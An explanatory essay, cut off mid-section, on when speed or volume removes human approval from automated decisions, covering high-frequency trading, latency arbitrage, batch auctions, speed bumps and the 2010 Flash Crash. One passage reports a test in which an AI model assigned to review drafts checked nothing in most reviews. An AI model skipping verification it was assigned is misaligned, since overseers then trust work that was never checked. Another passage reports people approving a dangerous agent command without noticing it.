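# Markets Where Speed Removes Human Approval, and Markets Where It Does Not

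## Human approval, delay and the cost of waiting

Organisations increasingly let software make decisions that employees used to make, such as whether to buy a share, accept a card payment or grant a loan. Some still have a person approve each decision before it takes effect. This is easy in lending, where a bank can leave a mortgage application with a loan officer for several days and lose little, but it can be impossible on a stock exchange. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) reports 18,520 crashes and spikes in share prices from 2006 to 2011 that each lasted less than 1.5 seconds. Two of its examples lasted 25 milliseconds, about a tenth of the time a person needs to press a button when a shape appears on a screen.

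Whether a person can approve each decision depends on latency and the decision window. Latency is the delay between an event and the response to it. The decision window is the time within which a response still has most of its value. If human approval delays the response beyond that window, a firm that insists on it loses money or cannot take part, however good its reviewers are. Firms also remove people from decisions that could easily wait, often because human attention is expensive, and it can be hard to tell from outside whether speed was the reason.

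### Three ways to keep a person involved

An approval step requires a system to wait for a person to say yes before it acts. Under supervision, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Pre-set limits are bounds on price, size, spending or scope that people set in advance and software enforces automatically.

Writers on AI oversight often use the terms human "in", "on" or "over" the loop instead. In *Principles into Practice*, the person in the loop is a pilot who uses an AI system to identify a target and then explicitly authorises each stage, which matches the approval step. A person on the loop monitors the system and can override it, which matches supervision. "Over the loop" matches pre-set limits less closely, because *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies it to people who set objectives and review aggregate performance, whether or not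 the software enforces a hard limit.

*Data Governance* ranks approval as the strongest and slowest form of control, but says it turns into rubber-stamping when volume rises. Over-the-loop control handles volume but detects harm to individuals late. A firm can combine these arrangements, for instance by letting software grant small loans within fixed limits and sending large ones to an officer.

Only the approval step adds human delay to every decision, but supervision also takes time, because the supervisor must notice a problem and act before the damage spreads. Researchers have timed this most thoroughly in partly automated cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) cites an analysis of 520 cases in which drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to resume control, with study averages from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A system making 1,000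 decisions a second would make another 2,720 before an operator as quick as the average driver took over. Pre-set limits avoid this delay, but they stop only the problems that someone foresaw.

### How quickly people can decide

Human approval takes at least as long as a simple reaction, which is pressing a button when something appears and requires no judgement. *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) reports an average of 231 milliseconds in 1,469 adults, or 213 after subtracting the delays of the monitor and mouse. In a companion experiment, reported in *Age-related slowing of response selection and production in a visual choice reaction time task* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015), 1,466 adults had to press one button for a blue P and another for letters of a different colour or shape, and their responses averaged 550 milliseconds.

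Taking in a scene adds more time. In *Aging and Visual Counting*, adults aged 60 or under needed roughly 360 to 465 milliseconds to count up to three dots, and about two seconds to count eight. A chess grandmaster needs around 650 milliseconds to see that her king is in checkmate, a figure Johnson and colleagues use as a benchmark for an expert trader. Reading a payment record or a contract is harder than these tasks, so reviewing one takes at least this long.

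Careful review can take hours or days, and the case may spend part of that time waiting for a reviewer. Software projects record this time well because every proposed change is timestamped. In the two open-source projects that *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) examines, the median change took about 20 hours and 9 hours to be accepted. In the most recent period, one change in ten took more than two weeks. Changes written by AI agents go through faster, but they have slowed. In the public projects covered by *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), their median time rose from roughly 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours by early 2026. Some of those changes had no review.

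A firm can ask its reviewers to hurry, but they will probably make worse decisions. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* reports that elite chess players spent less time on each move and blundered more between moves 21 and 40, as their clocks ran down. After the time control at move 40, they slowed down again and blundered less. Harder positions might explain some of the rise in blunders, but the reversal after move 40 suggests that time pressure was a cause.

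### Why firms drop the approval step

Three pressures can remove human approval. One is a hard deadline, after which a response is useless whatever rivals do. What happens at the deadline then matters a great deal. Researchers at the University of Southern California learned this from software assistants that rescheduled their colleagues' meetings. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes how an assistant would ask its user for a decision and wait indefinitely while the other attendees sat in the meeting room. The team added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided for itself. One assistant reached the limit and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting.

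In a speed race, the gain goes to whoever responds first, so the time a firm has to respond shrinks whenever its fastest rival gets faster. High-frequency trading is the standard example. A firm that gives its reviewers more time loses the race, although an exchange or a regulator could slow every competitor at once.

Volume pressure arises when decisions are too numerous and too small to justify a person's time, even if none of them is urgent. At Meta, for example, engineers were short of time to review code changes, though no competitor was racing them to approve the changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that over one year the amount of code in each change rose by 105.9% and the number of changes per developer by 51%, mostly because of AI agents, while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

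Meta responded with RADAR, a system that has reviewed more than 535,000 software changes and put more than 331,000 of them into use. It works within preset limits, including a maximum risk score, a daily cap on changes from each automated source and a ban on sources that have caused incidents. Developers later reversed the changes RADAR put into use a third as often as other changes, and production incidents were a fiftieth as frequent. But RADAR handles only changes that already look safe, so those figures cannot show that it reviews better than people do.

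Higher volume also makes the remaining human approval less thorough. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief had told engineers to double their output with AI. The load on each reviewer doubled, automated review came to cover more changes than human review, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat, so on that measure the lighter review did no visible harm.

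### When review pays

Whether an approval step is worth its cost depends on a few quantities. Let p be the chance that the software's decision is wrong, L the loss from an error, q the share of errors that a reviewer catches and c the cost of the reviewer's time. Let V(0) be the value of acting at once and V(T) the value of acting after a wait of length T. Acting at once yields V(0) − p·L on average. With review the firm gets V(T) − p·(1 − q)·L − c. The second amount is larger when

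**p·q·L > c + [V(0) − V(T)]**

The left side is the expected loss that review prevents, and the right side is what review costs in wages and in value lost by waiting. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives an equivalent rule without the waiting term, but says a practical model may also need to include queueing delay. The waiting term follows Scerri and colleagues, who subtract a penalty that grows until a deadline from the quality of a person's decision.

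Each pressure affects the condition differently. Under a hard deadline, V(T) may hold steady until the cut-off, then falls to zero. In a speed race, V(T) drops sharply once the fastest rival has acted. Under volume pressure, V(T) barely changes, but c alone exceeds p·q·L.

Suppose each order a trading program places has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being bad, a bad order costs the firm £1,000, and a human reviewer would catch 80% of bad orders. Review then prevents an expected loss of 0.001 × 0.8 × £1,000, or 80p, per order. If the firm loses £2 because the price moves while an order waits for review, it is £1.20 worse off per order, even before paying the reviewer.

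Suppose a lending program is wrong on 2% of loans, each error costs £300,000, and a loan officer catches half the errors. Review then prevents an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × £300,000, or £3,000, in losses per loan and costs £300, including the cost of delay. The lender would break even if the officer caught only one error in twenty.

Even without time pressure, checking may not be worthwhile. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which an AI model reviewed drafts and was told that each lookup would take 3 minutes and each missed error would waste 10 hours. A full check took 27 minutes, so it saved time on average only if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong. When the researchers set the error rate at 2%, the model checked nothing in three out of four reviews.

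The hardest quantity to know is q, and firms may overestimate it. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had 1,053 paid testers approve or refuse its programming tool's commands one at a time, and slipped in one clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published the result to support replacing these prompts with an automated check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so people with more at stake might do better. In ordinary use, people approved 97% of single commands but rejected 39% of the plans the tool proposed, which suggests that they look harder at a few large questions than at many small ones. A reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to q. *Dependable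 Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, who felt confident while missing silent defects.

The waiting time T depends on the queue as well as on how long the reading takes. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a standard result from queueing theory that the average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the fraction of the reviewers' capacity in use. For a hypothetical team that needs 15 minutes per case on average, with a typical spread around it, the average wait is 15 minutes at 50% of capacity, two and a quarter hours at 90%, and four and three-quarter hours at 95%. The paper also shows that reviewers who want to keep the whole queue moving will rationally check fewer cases, and check them less closely. A rise in volume therefore both lengthens T and lowers q.

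The condition also assumes that the reviewer never blocks a legitimate action. Real reviewers sometimes do, and *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) includes the cost of these false positives in the cost of review. False positives matter most where bad actions are rare. In the trading example there are 999 good orders for every bad one, so a reviewer who wrongly stopped 1% of the good orders would block about ten of them for each bad order submitted.

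### Repeated faults and other people's losses

The condition assumes that errors are independent, but software errors often aren't, because every copy of a program has the same fault. Suppose the invented trading program places a million orders a day. If its errors are independent, about 1,000 orders go wrong each day and the firm loses close to £1 million daily, a loss it can see and budget for. If instead a single fault spoils every order on one day in a thousand, the average loss is the same, but the firm loses £1 billion on that day. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost money through a repeated error of this kind in 2012.

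A human check is worth more when bad orders come in a run, because catching the first can prevent all the rest. That benefit is far larger than the 80p in the example, but the firm does not need to approve every order to get it. A supervisor who stops the program early, or a limit on total losses, can prevent most of the damage without delaying individual trades.

The other difficulty is whose loss L measures. A firm choosing whether to pay for review counts only the loss it bears itself, its private loss, while the social loss also includes what everyone else bears. If the lender in the example bore only £20,000 of each £300,000 error, and borrowers or insurers bore the rest, review would be worth £200 a loan to the lender and would still cost £300. The lender would drop it, although review saves everyone together a net £2,700 a loan. With delay, the private loss can be larger than the social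 loss, because when a slow trader loses £2 to a faster rival, much of that £2 is the rival's gain.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this gap to widen as AI agents take on more work. In their theoretical model, skipping verification is rational for each firm because the firm benefits immediately, while much of the risk falls on others or comes later. They propose making firms liable for the harm and requiring financial guarantees in proportion to it, so the lender would have to take the full £300,000 into account. But a firm can pay only what its assets and insurance cover. If a trading firm with £100 million and no insurance lost £1 billion in a day, other people would bear £900 million of the loss. Catalini and colleagues accept that private insurers may be unable to cover the largest risks.

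## High-frequency trading and the race for microseconds

High-frequency trading firms use software to buy and sell shares and other assets within fractions of a second. In the 1990s and early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks still handled most trades in financial markets, according to *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021). Computers now do almost all of that work. Much of it would probably have been automated even without a race for speed, because software is cheaper than a trader and can quote prices in thousands of securities at once. But in part of the business, firms win or lose by a few millionths of a second because of how exchanges process orders.

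### The continuous limit order book

Most exchanges keep a continuous limit order book, a list of offers to buy and sell a security, each at a stated price. Market makers are firms that post offers on both sides and earn the difference between the two prices, called the bid-ask spread. A market maker that buys at £9.99 and sells at £10.01 earns 2p on each share. Investors who want to trade immediately pay for this service. When a new order matches an offer in the book, the exchange completes the trade at once, and if several offers have the same price, the oldest usually trades first.

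The exchange accepts messages at any moment and processes them one at a time. Trading floors had a similar rule, but two brokers who shouted within the same second were more or less tied. A computer can separate messages that arrive a billionth of a second apart, and the first one gets the whole trade. This matters most when the price of an offer in the order book has just gone out of date.

### Latency arbitrage in the S&P 500

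Latency arbitrage means profiting from an out-of-date price before the firm quoting it can change it. The standard example, used in *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions* (Budish, 2023), involves two investments that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies: a futures contract that trades in Chicago, and a fund that holds the companies' shares and trades on exchanges with data centres in New Jersey. A share in the fund is worth about a tenth of the index, so when the index rises by one point, the fund share should rise by about 10 cents.

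Suppose the future stands at 5,000 points and a market maker in New Jersey is offering fund shares at $500.01. A large order in Chicago pushes the future up to 5,001. The fund is now worth about $500.10 a share, but the offer at $500.01 is still in the book. A few milliseconds later, several firms' computers in New Jersey receive the new futures price at almost the same moment. The market maker's computer sends a message to cancel the offer, and its rivals' computers send orders to buy at $500.01. Traders call it sniping when one of the buy orders arrives first, in which case the rival gains about 9 cents a share and the market maker loses the same amount.

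Nobody in this example has private information or needs to think hard. The future went up, so the fund will too. A human reviewer would catch few errors in such a mechanical decision, and the cheap shares would be gone before the reviewer approved the order. In the condition from the previous section, the benefit of review is therefore small and a delayed order is worth nothing.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year. Similar pairs exist for gold, oil, Treasury bonds and currencies. American shares also trade on more than a dozen exchanges, so a price change on one of them can start a race on all the others.

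### Why a fast market maker still gets caught

It might seem that a market maker could protect itself by being as fast as everyone else. Budish, Cramton and Shim showed that this isn't enough. Suppose N firms are equally fast. One of them is quoting a price, and the other N − 1 are watching for it to go out of date. When public news moves the price, all N firms send a message at the same moment: one cancellation and N − 1 orders to trade. The exchange has to process one message first, and each has the same 1/N chance. The market maker escapes only if its cancellation comes first, so the chance that a rival catches it is

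**1 − 1/N = (N − 1)/N**

When six equally fast firms race, the market maker cancels its outdated quote in time only one time in six. A rival trades against the quote first about 83% of the time. A faster computer improves a firm's odds only until the other five buy one too.

Market makers recover this loss by charging investors a wider spread. Let i be the number of investors' orders per minute, h half the spread, j the number of times per minute that news moves the price by more than h, and g the market maker's average loss when a rival then catches its old price. The market maker earns i·h from investors and loses j·g·(N − 1)/N to snipers. Each sniper wins one race in N and earns j·g/N. Firms can choose either role, so in equilibrium both must pay equally well, which requires

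**i·h = j·g**

The condition includes neither N nor the firms' speed, so the spread stays the same however many firms race and however fast they become. If investors send five orders a minute and news moves the price by 3p once a minute, the condition holds when h is 0.5p, because 5 × 0.5p and 1 × (3p − 0.5p) both equal 2.5p. Investors then pay 2.5p a minute in total, and if there are six firms, each gets about 0.42p of it, whether it quotes or snipes. The model leaves out every other reason for a spread, such as the risk of trading with someone who has private information, so without sniping the spread in this example would be zero.

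By the same calculation, a market maker that waited for human approval would lose every race, so it would earn 2.5p a minute from investors and lose all of it to snipers. It could stay in the market, but it would have nothing left to pay its staff.

### An arms race that no firm can leave alone

Budish, Cramton and Shim measured how long price gaps lasted between the S&P 500 future and the fund tracking the index. The median duration fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011 as firms got faster. The median profit from each gap stayed near 0.08 index points per unit traded, or a little under one cent on a fund share, whereas ordinary competition would have reduced it.

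Even the 2005 figure is less than half of a person's average simple reaction time. People were already too slow to compete, so later spending affected only which computers were fastest. In 2010, for instance, Spread Networks spent $300 million on a straighter cable between New York and Chicago, which cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Budish says faster links soon made it obsolete.

The firms face a prisoner's dilemma. They would all earn more if they all stopped buying speed, but a firm that stopped alone would lose races to the others. For example, six firms might share races worth £60 million a year, and a new link might cost each buyer £8 million a year. If nobody buys it, each firm earns £10 million. If one firm buys it alone, that firm wins every race and earns £52 million. If all six buy it, they split the races evenly and each earns £2 million. If only one firm refuses,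 it earns nothing. Each firm earns more by buying whatever the others do, so all six buy and each earns £8 million less than if none had.

Some firms do leave the race by giving up the business. Judge Rosenbaum (2026), in *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, cites Volant Trading, a market maker that quit trading options because staying fast was getting more expensive. (An option is a right to buy or sell a security at a fixed price until a set date.) Another firm reported spending at least $10 million a year just to reduce its losses to snipers. Both companies were supporting a new exchange designed to slow the race, so they had reason to stress these costs, but a firm would lose business by leaving a market just to support its argument.

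### Measuring the race in London

Ordinary market data cannot show how common these races are, because an order that arrives too late doesn't change the order book and so isn't recorded there. Aquilina and colleagues used a British regulator's legal powers to obtain the London Stock Exchange's full record of messages, including failed ones, for the 350 largest listed companies over nine weeks in the autumn of 2015. They counted a race whenever several firms tried to take or cancel the same offer at almost the same time and some of them failed.

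The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The most common margin between the winner and the first loser was 5 to 10 microseconds. A person's simple reaction time is at least 23,000 times as long. The margins were so small that in about 4% of races, random variation inside the exchange's system reversed the order of the messages, and the winner's had reached the exchange slightly after the loser's.

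These races made up about 22% of trading volume in FTSE 100 shares. The average race was worth only about £2, and a race at the 90th percentile was worth about £7. In around a fifth of races, the winner lost money, measured at prices one second later. But with 537 races a day in each of 100 shares, the total was roughly £107,000 a day.

Six firms won 82% of the races and lost 87% of them, because they entered nearly all of them. They did about 80% of the sniping but posted only 42% of the offers that snipers took, so much of the money passed from slower firms to the fastest six. Many slower firms still quoted prices, which fits the prediction that they can stay in the market but earn little.

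The researchers estimated that races cost investors about 0.005% of what they trade, or £5 on a £100,000 purchase. Eliminating the races on an exchange would make trading there 17% cheaper, measured by the spread that investors actually pay. Applied to share trading worldwide, the London rate gives about $5 billion a year. That figure is rough because it assumes that nine weeks of London trading in 2015 are typical of other exchanges.

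### The industry's reply

The London data are strong evidence that latency arbitrage is widespread in shares, although Bill Harts, who ran a lobby group for high-frequency traders, called widespread latency arbitrage "a myth" in 2016. The industry's better argument is that trading costs have fallen over a long period. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) studied the New York Stock Exchange's introduction of automatic quote updates in 2003. The exchange phased the system in, which allowed a comparison between shares that had it and shares that didn't. Automated trading increased and spreads narrowed, especially for large companies.

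Aquilina and colleagues agree that electronic trading has made markets cheaper overall, but add that most of the improvement came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, when the fastest firms still led by milliseconds or longer. Investors probably gained a great deal when software replaced floor traders and much less from the later race to make that software faster. The two gains are hard to separate completely, since a market maker that can update its prices quickly can quote a narrower spread.

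### What people still decide

People at trading firms now make the decisions that can wait. They choose which markets to enter, design and test the trading programs, set limits in advance on the size and price of orders, and judge whether a faster link is worth its price. Aquilina and colleagues list microwave links, specialised hardware and space beside the exchange's servers among the costs of the race, but suggest that skilled staff may matter most.

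The race also affects how carefully the software can check its own orders. A check that takes one microsecond uses up between a tenth and a fifth of the typical winning margin in London. Budish, citing the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, says firms have to trade off error-checking against speed. A firm that has removed human approval can therefore also feel pressure to weaken the automatic limits that replaced it.

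Human supervisors can still stop a program that has been losing money for several minutes. Shorter disturbances, such as the crashes and spikes that Johnson and colleagues counted, end before anyone can react. To count as a crash, a price had to fall at least ten times in a row and by more than 0.8% in total. Spikes had to meet the same test for price rises.

In a 2013 study in *Scientific Reports*, Johnson and colleagues found that these sharp price moves were more frequent and followed a different statistical pattern when they lasted less than about a second. They interpreted this as a shift from trading by people and machines to trading by machines alone. In their model, many fast programs choose from a small number of strategies, so many of them often buy together or sell together and push the price sharply in one direction.

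However, the speed of a crash is not enough to identify who caused it. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, examined similar events in four volatile months and blamed market rules more than competing programs. American rules allow an order type called an intermarket sweep, which trades against orders on several exchanges at once. One large sweep can use up all the orders near the current price and move the price within milliseconds, even if a person took hours to decide to sell.

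*High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) used data that identified high-frequency firms. When a single share moved sharply, these firms on average traded against the move, which dampened it. When several shares moved sharply at once, they added to the pressure. The study measured price changes over ten seconds, so it may have missed what happens in the shortest events. Whatever starts a 25-millisecond crash, it is too short for a supervisor to react, and only a limit set in advance or an automatic trading pause could interrupt it.

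### Frequent batch auctions

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed ending the race with frequent batch auctions. In these auctions, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, treats them as simultaneous, and processes them together at a single price.

This weakens the advantage of speed in two ways. Let τ be the length of the interval and δ the fast firm's lead over a slow one. If news arrives early in the interval, both firms can respond before the auction. If it arrives at the very end, neither can. The lead matters only for news that arrives in a window of length δ, which makes up a fraction

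**δ/τ**

of the interval. With a lead of 100 microseconds and an interval of 100 milliseconds, it matters for one piece of news in a thousand. On a continuous exchange it matters every time.

The auction also makes firms compete on price in that remaining window, so an extra microsecond is worth very little. Suppose a slow firm is offering shares at £10.00 when news makes them worth £10.03. On a continuous exchange, the first buyer gets them for £10.00. In an auction, several fast firms bid for the same shares, and a bid of £10.01 loses to one of £10.02. The price rises to about £10.03, and the slow firm receives it.

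Taiwan's stock exchange ran batch auctions throughout the day until it switched to continuous trading in 2020. Chicago Booth Review's *A Market without HFT?* (2023) describes two studies of the switch, which agree that it hurt slow traders but disagree about whether the other benefits were worth it. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko found that trading volume rose because fast traders were profiting at the expense of slower ones, and that trading became more expensive overall. Lee, Riccó and Wang also found that individual investors lost more on shares in small and medium-sized companies, but that those companies' share prices rose and became more efficient. They concluded that continuous trading was better on balance.

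### How long an interval would let people back in?

Holding an auction every 100 milliseconds would end the race between computers, but it would still be too fast for people to take part again, because nobody can read a price and respond in that time. Even a person who only had to choose between two buttons would respond five or six auctions later than the software.

The fraction δ/τ shows roughly how long the interval would have to be. If δ is the time a person needs and the computer's delay is negligible, the computer's lead matters for one piece of news in ten when the interval is 10δ, and for one in a hundred when it is 100δ. The first three delays below are the measured or benchmark times from the previous section, and the last two are assumptions.

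| What the person does | Time needed | Interval for 1 in 10 | Interval for 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses a button when something appears | 0.231 seconds | 2.3 seconds | 23 seconds |
| Chooses between two buttons | 0.55 seconds | 5.5 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Recognises checkmate, as a grandmaster | 0.65 seconds | 6.5 seconds | 65 seconds |
| Reads a short summary and approves an order | 2 minutes | 20 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |
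| Discusses a trade with a colleague | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 50 hours |

If auctions were a few seconds apart, a person could press a button in time, but real review would need auctions held a few times a day at most. Infrequent auctions are technically easy, since exchanges already hold one when the market opens and another when it closes. But they would hurt investors, who would have to wait for each trade while prices elsewhere moved. Budish says more research is needed on the best interval and on the benefits and drawbacks of a much longer one.

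Even a long interval between auctions would not make it practical for people to approve every order. If auctions were 20 minutes apart and each order took two minutes to review, a reviewer could approve ten orders per auction. American exchanges list about 1.5 million different options, and a change in one share price can require a market maker to update hundreds or thousands of them. Slower auctions would end the speed race, but the pressure from volume would remain. People could again handle large, unusual trades, while software would still quote most prices.

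### Speed bumps

Some exchanges have tried the smaller change of delaying incoming orders slightly. The best-known is IEX, an American exchange that sends every order through a 38-mile coil of fibre-optic cable, which adds 350 microseconds. IEX's protection comes from combining the coil with software that receives other exchanges' prices without that delay. The coil alone would not help market makers, because it would delay their cancellations as much as the snipers' orders.

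Suppose a price changes on another exchange and the news takes 200 microseconds to reach IEX. A sniper's order might arrive at the same time, but it then spends 350 microseconds in the coil. During that time, IEX's software can predict where the price is heading and move the market maker's offer. By the time the order leaves the coil, 550 microseconds after the price change, there is no outdated offer for it to take.

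IEX found that 24% of the trading in its share market took place during the 0.007% of the day, less than two seconds in a normal trading day, when its software detected that a price was about to change. Ordinary investors could hardly have timed their orders so precisely, and a federal appeals court treated the pattern as strong evidence of latency arbitrage when it upheld the design in 2022.

IEX then applied to run a similar options exchange, where market makers can choose whether to have the software cancel or reprice their offers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, approved it in September 2025. Citadel Securities, a trading firm that handles about 30% of American options volume, sued to stop it, arguing that the SEC had no numerical evidence of latency arbitrage in options and that the software would also affect ordinary investors.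 Rosenbaum rejected both arguments in May 2026, pointing to comments from five market makers and to IEX's estimate that the protection would be active for less than 0.001% of the day on average.

Citadel replied that the figure reached 0.2% for some options, and that ordinary investors might also trade most when prices are moving. The court thought this possible, but Citadel had offered no evidence for it. The ruling leaves the economic question partly open, because the court had to decide only whether the SEC's conclusions were reasonable. Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Securities Loses Court Fight Over New IEX Options Venue* (2026) reported that the decision cleared the way for a launch later in the year. OCC, the clearing house that settles American options trades, announced in October that it would serve the new exchange (OCC, 2026).

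IEX's 350-microsecond delay is about 1/660 of a person's reaction time, too short for a person to approve a trade. The market maker's software no longer has to race to cancel orders on IEX because the exchange's software does the job instead.

### Why exchanges keep the race

*A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2024) explains why most exchanges don't welcome a design that makes trading cheaper for their customers. American exchanges earn only about a hundredth of a cent per share from each side of a trade. They earn far more from selling speed, through fast data feeds and the right to place a computer near the exchange's own. Few firms would pay for these services without a speed race. The three largest exchange groups made between $675 million and $790 million from them in 2015 and, by the paper's estimate, $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion in 2022.

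In their model, the first exchange to end latency arbitrage would attract a lot of trading and could charge more for it. But rivals could copy the design. Competition would then push trading fees back to almost nothing, and the revenue from selling speed would be gone as well. Let Π be the yearly profit from being the only exchange with the new design, r the share of all future profits, in today's money, that comes before rivals copy it, and S the yearly revenue from selling speed. An exchange prefers to keep continuous trading if

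**r·Π ≤ S**

If being first were worth $2 billion a year, but rivals copied the design so quickly that r was only 5%, the change would be worth the equivalent of $100 million a year. An exchange earning $300 million a year from selling speed would therefore keep its current design. The exchanges are also in a prisoner's dilemma, but theirs works against reform, since each could gain briefly by ending the race but all of them earn more if none does.

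The model also predicts that exchanges that earn little from speed will be the most willing to change, and the record so far fits. In 2017 the small Chicago Stock Exchange proposed a speed bump that would have addressed latency arbitrage thoroughly, and larger exchanges opposed it. The owner of the New York Stock Exchange then bought the Chicago exchange and withdrew the proposal in 2018. IEX, a newcomer, has about 3% of American share trading. This is far less than the model predicts for a successful reformer, although Budish and colleagues say that IEX's design addresses only some latency arbitrage.

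New exchanges can also choose to compete for fast traders. Options Xchange Group (2026) announced in November that it had applied to open two options exchanges. One would fill orders by price and then by time of arrival, which the company says will appeal to firms that want low latency. The other would divide each trade among market makers according to the size of their offers. Being first in the queue would matter less there, but the first sniper to reach an out-of-date price could still take it.

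Investors bear the cost of the race, but at £5 on a £100,000 trade, each has little reason to campaign against it, while a handful of trading firms and exchanges would lose a great deal if it ended. Budish and colleagues think that regulators could break the deadlock without forcing every exchange to change. Regulators could ban rivals from copying a new design for a year or two, which would make going first worthwhile. They could also make it cheaper and less risky for a new exchange to win approval. IEX raised more than $100 million before it received its licence.

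## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The Flash Crash was a sudden fall and recovery in American share and futures prices on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. It temporarily wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value, according to UC Santa Cruz (2016), and lasted about 36 minutes. Unlike in the 25-millisecond crashes described earlier, people had time to step in, and some of their actions made the crash worse.

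Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, published the official account that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 that trades only on the electronic system of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Bad economic news from Europe had unsettled traders all day, and buyers were getting scarce. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against further losses on shares it owned. Each minute, the program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded across the market in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

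High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts, as did investors and arbitrageurs. The arbitrageurs bought futures while selling shares, or the fund that tracks the S&P 500, so the selling spread from Chicago to the stock exchanges. The high-frequency traders soon wanted to sell what they had bought, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts, competing with the fund company's program. After that they traded mostly with each other. According to the staff report, in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

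By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the order book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050, less than 1% of the buying depth at the start of the day. The E-mini was 7.7% below its highest price since 2 p.m. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, and the price soon began to recover.

Many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, had been trading at around $40. Donohue (2010), then chief executive of the exchange's owner, CME Group, told regulators in *Statement of Craig S. Donohue* that they sold for a penny at 2:47:54. Other shares sold for as much as $100,000.

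These absurd prices came from stub quotes, quotes so far from the real price that the firms posting them never expect to trade at them. Some market makers used them to meet a duty to quote a price. When the genuine bids ran out, an order to sell at any price went to the next buyer in the book, who might be offering a penny. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

### How a volume target speeds itself up

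The program trades 9% of volume, so it sells less when the market is quiet. But volume includes trades in which intermediaries pass the same contracts around, so the program responds to a burst of reselling as it would to a burst of demand.

Suppose other traders exchange B contracts a minute whatever the program does, and intermediaries resell each of the program's contracts k times within the minute. If the program sells S(t) contracts in minute t, total volume that minute is B + (1 + k)·S(t), and in the next minute the program sells

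**S(t + 1) = 0.09 · [B + (1 + k)·S(t)]**

The table shows the program's sales when B is 1,000.

| Minute | No resale | 5 resales per contract | 10 resales per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 98 | 139 | 179 |
| 3 | 99 | 165 | 267 |
| 4 | 99 | 179 | 355 |
| 5 | 99 | 187 | 441 |

Without resale, the program settles at about 99 contracts a minute. With five resales it settles at about 196, and with ten it rises to 9,000. Beyond about ten resales, its sales grow without limit because each contract sold adds more than one contract to the next minute's sales. This growth occurs even though no investor in the example wants to own more contracts than before.

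In a real market, k changes from minute to minute, and on 6 May volume also rose because other people were selling. The example shows only that the program could not distinguish between causes of rising volume. A price limit would have slowed the program as buyers disappeared.

### The seller had time

Nothing in the market forced the fund company to sell this quickly. For an earlier sale of similar size, it had combined manual trading with several programs whose orders depended on price and time as well as volume. According to the staff report, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell that time and about 20 minutes on 6 May. The average rate rose from at most 250 contracts a minute to about 3,750.

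The company was not competing on speed. Whoever chose the program could have spent ten minutes discussing its settings with a colleague, at the risk that prices would fall a little further in the meantime. In the condition for when review is worthwhile, V(0) − V(T) was small for that one decision, and the possible loss L was very large. Once the program was running, its settings determined each order, so approving the orders one by one would have added little.

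A price limit does carry a risk for the seller, because a program that stops whenever prices drop leaves the company exposed to the losses it was trying to avoid. The company might reasonably have accepted a worse price to finish sooner, and CME Group (2010) defended the order as legitimate and in line with normal practice. But selling fast not only lowered the prices the company received for its own contracts, it also caused other investors to lose money on trades they would never have made in a calmer market.

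### What the fast traders did

For *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, including the account on each side. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour, classing an account as an intermediary if it bought and sold all day but never held much. They called the 16 most active intermediaries high-frequency traders and the rest market makers.

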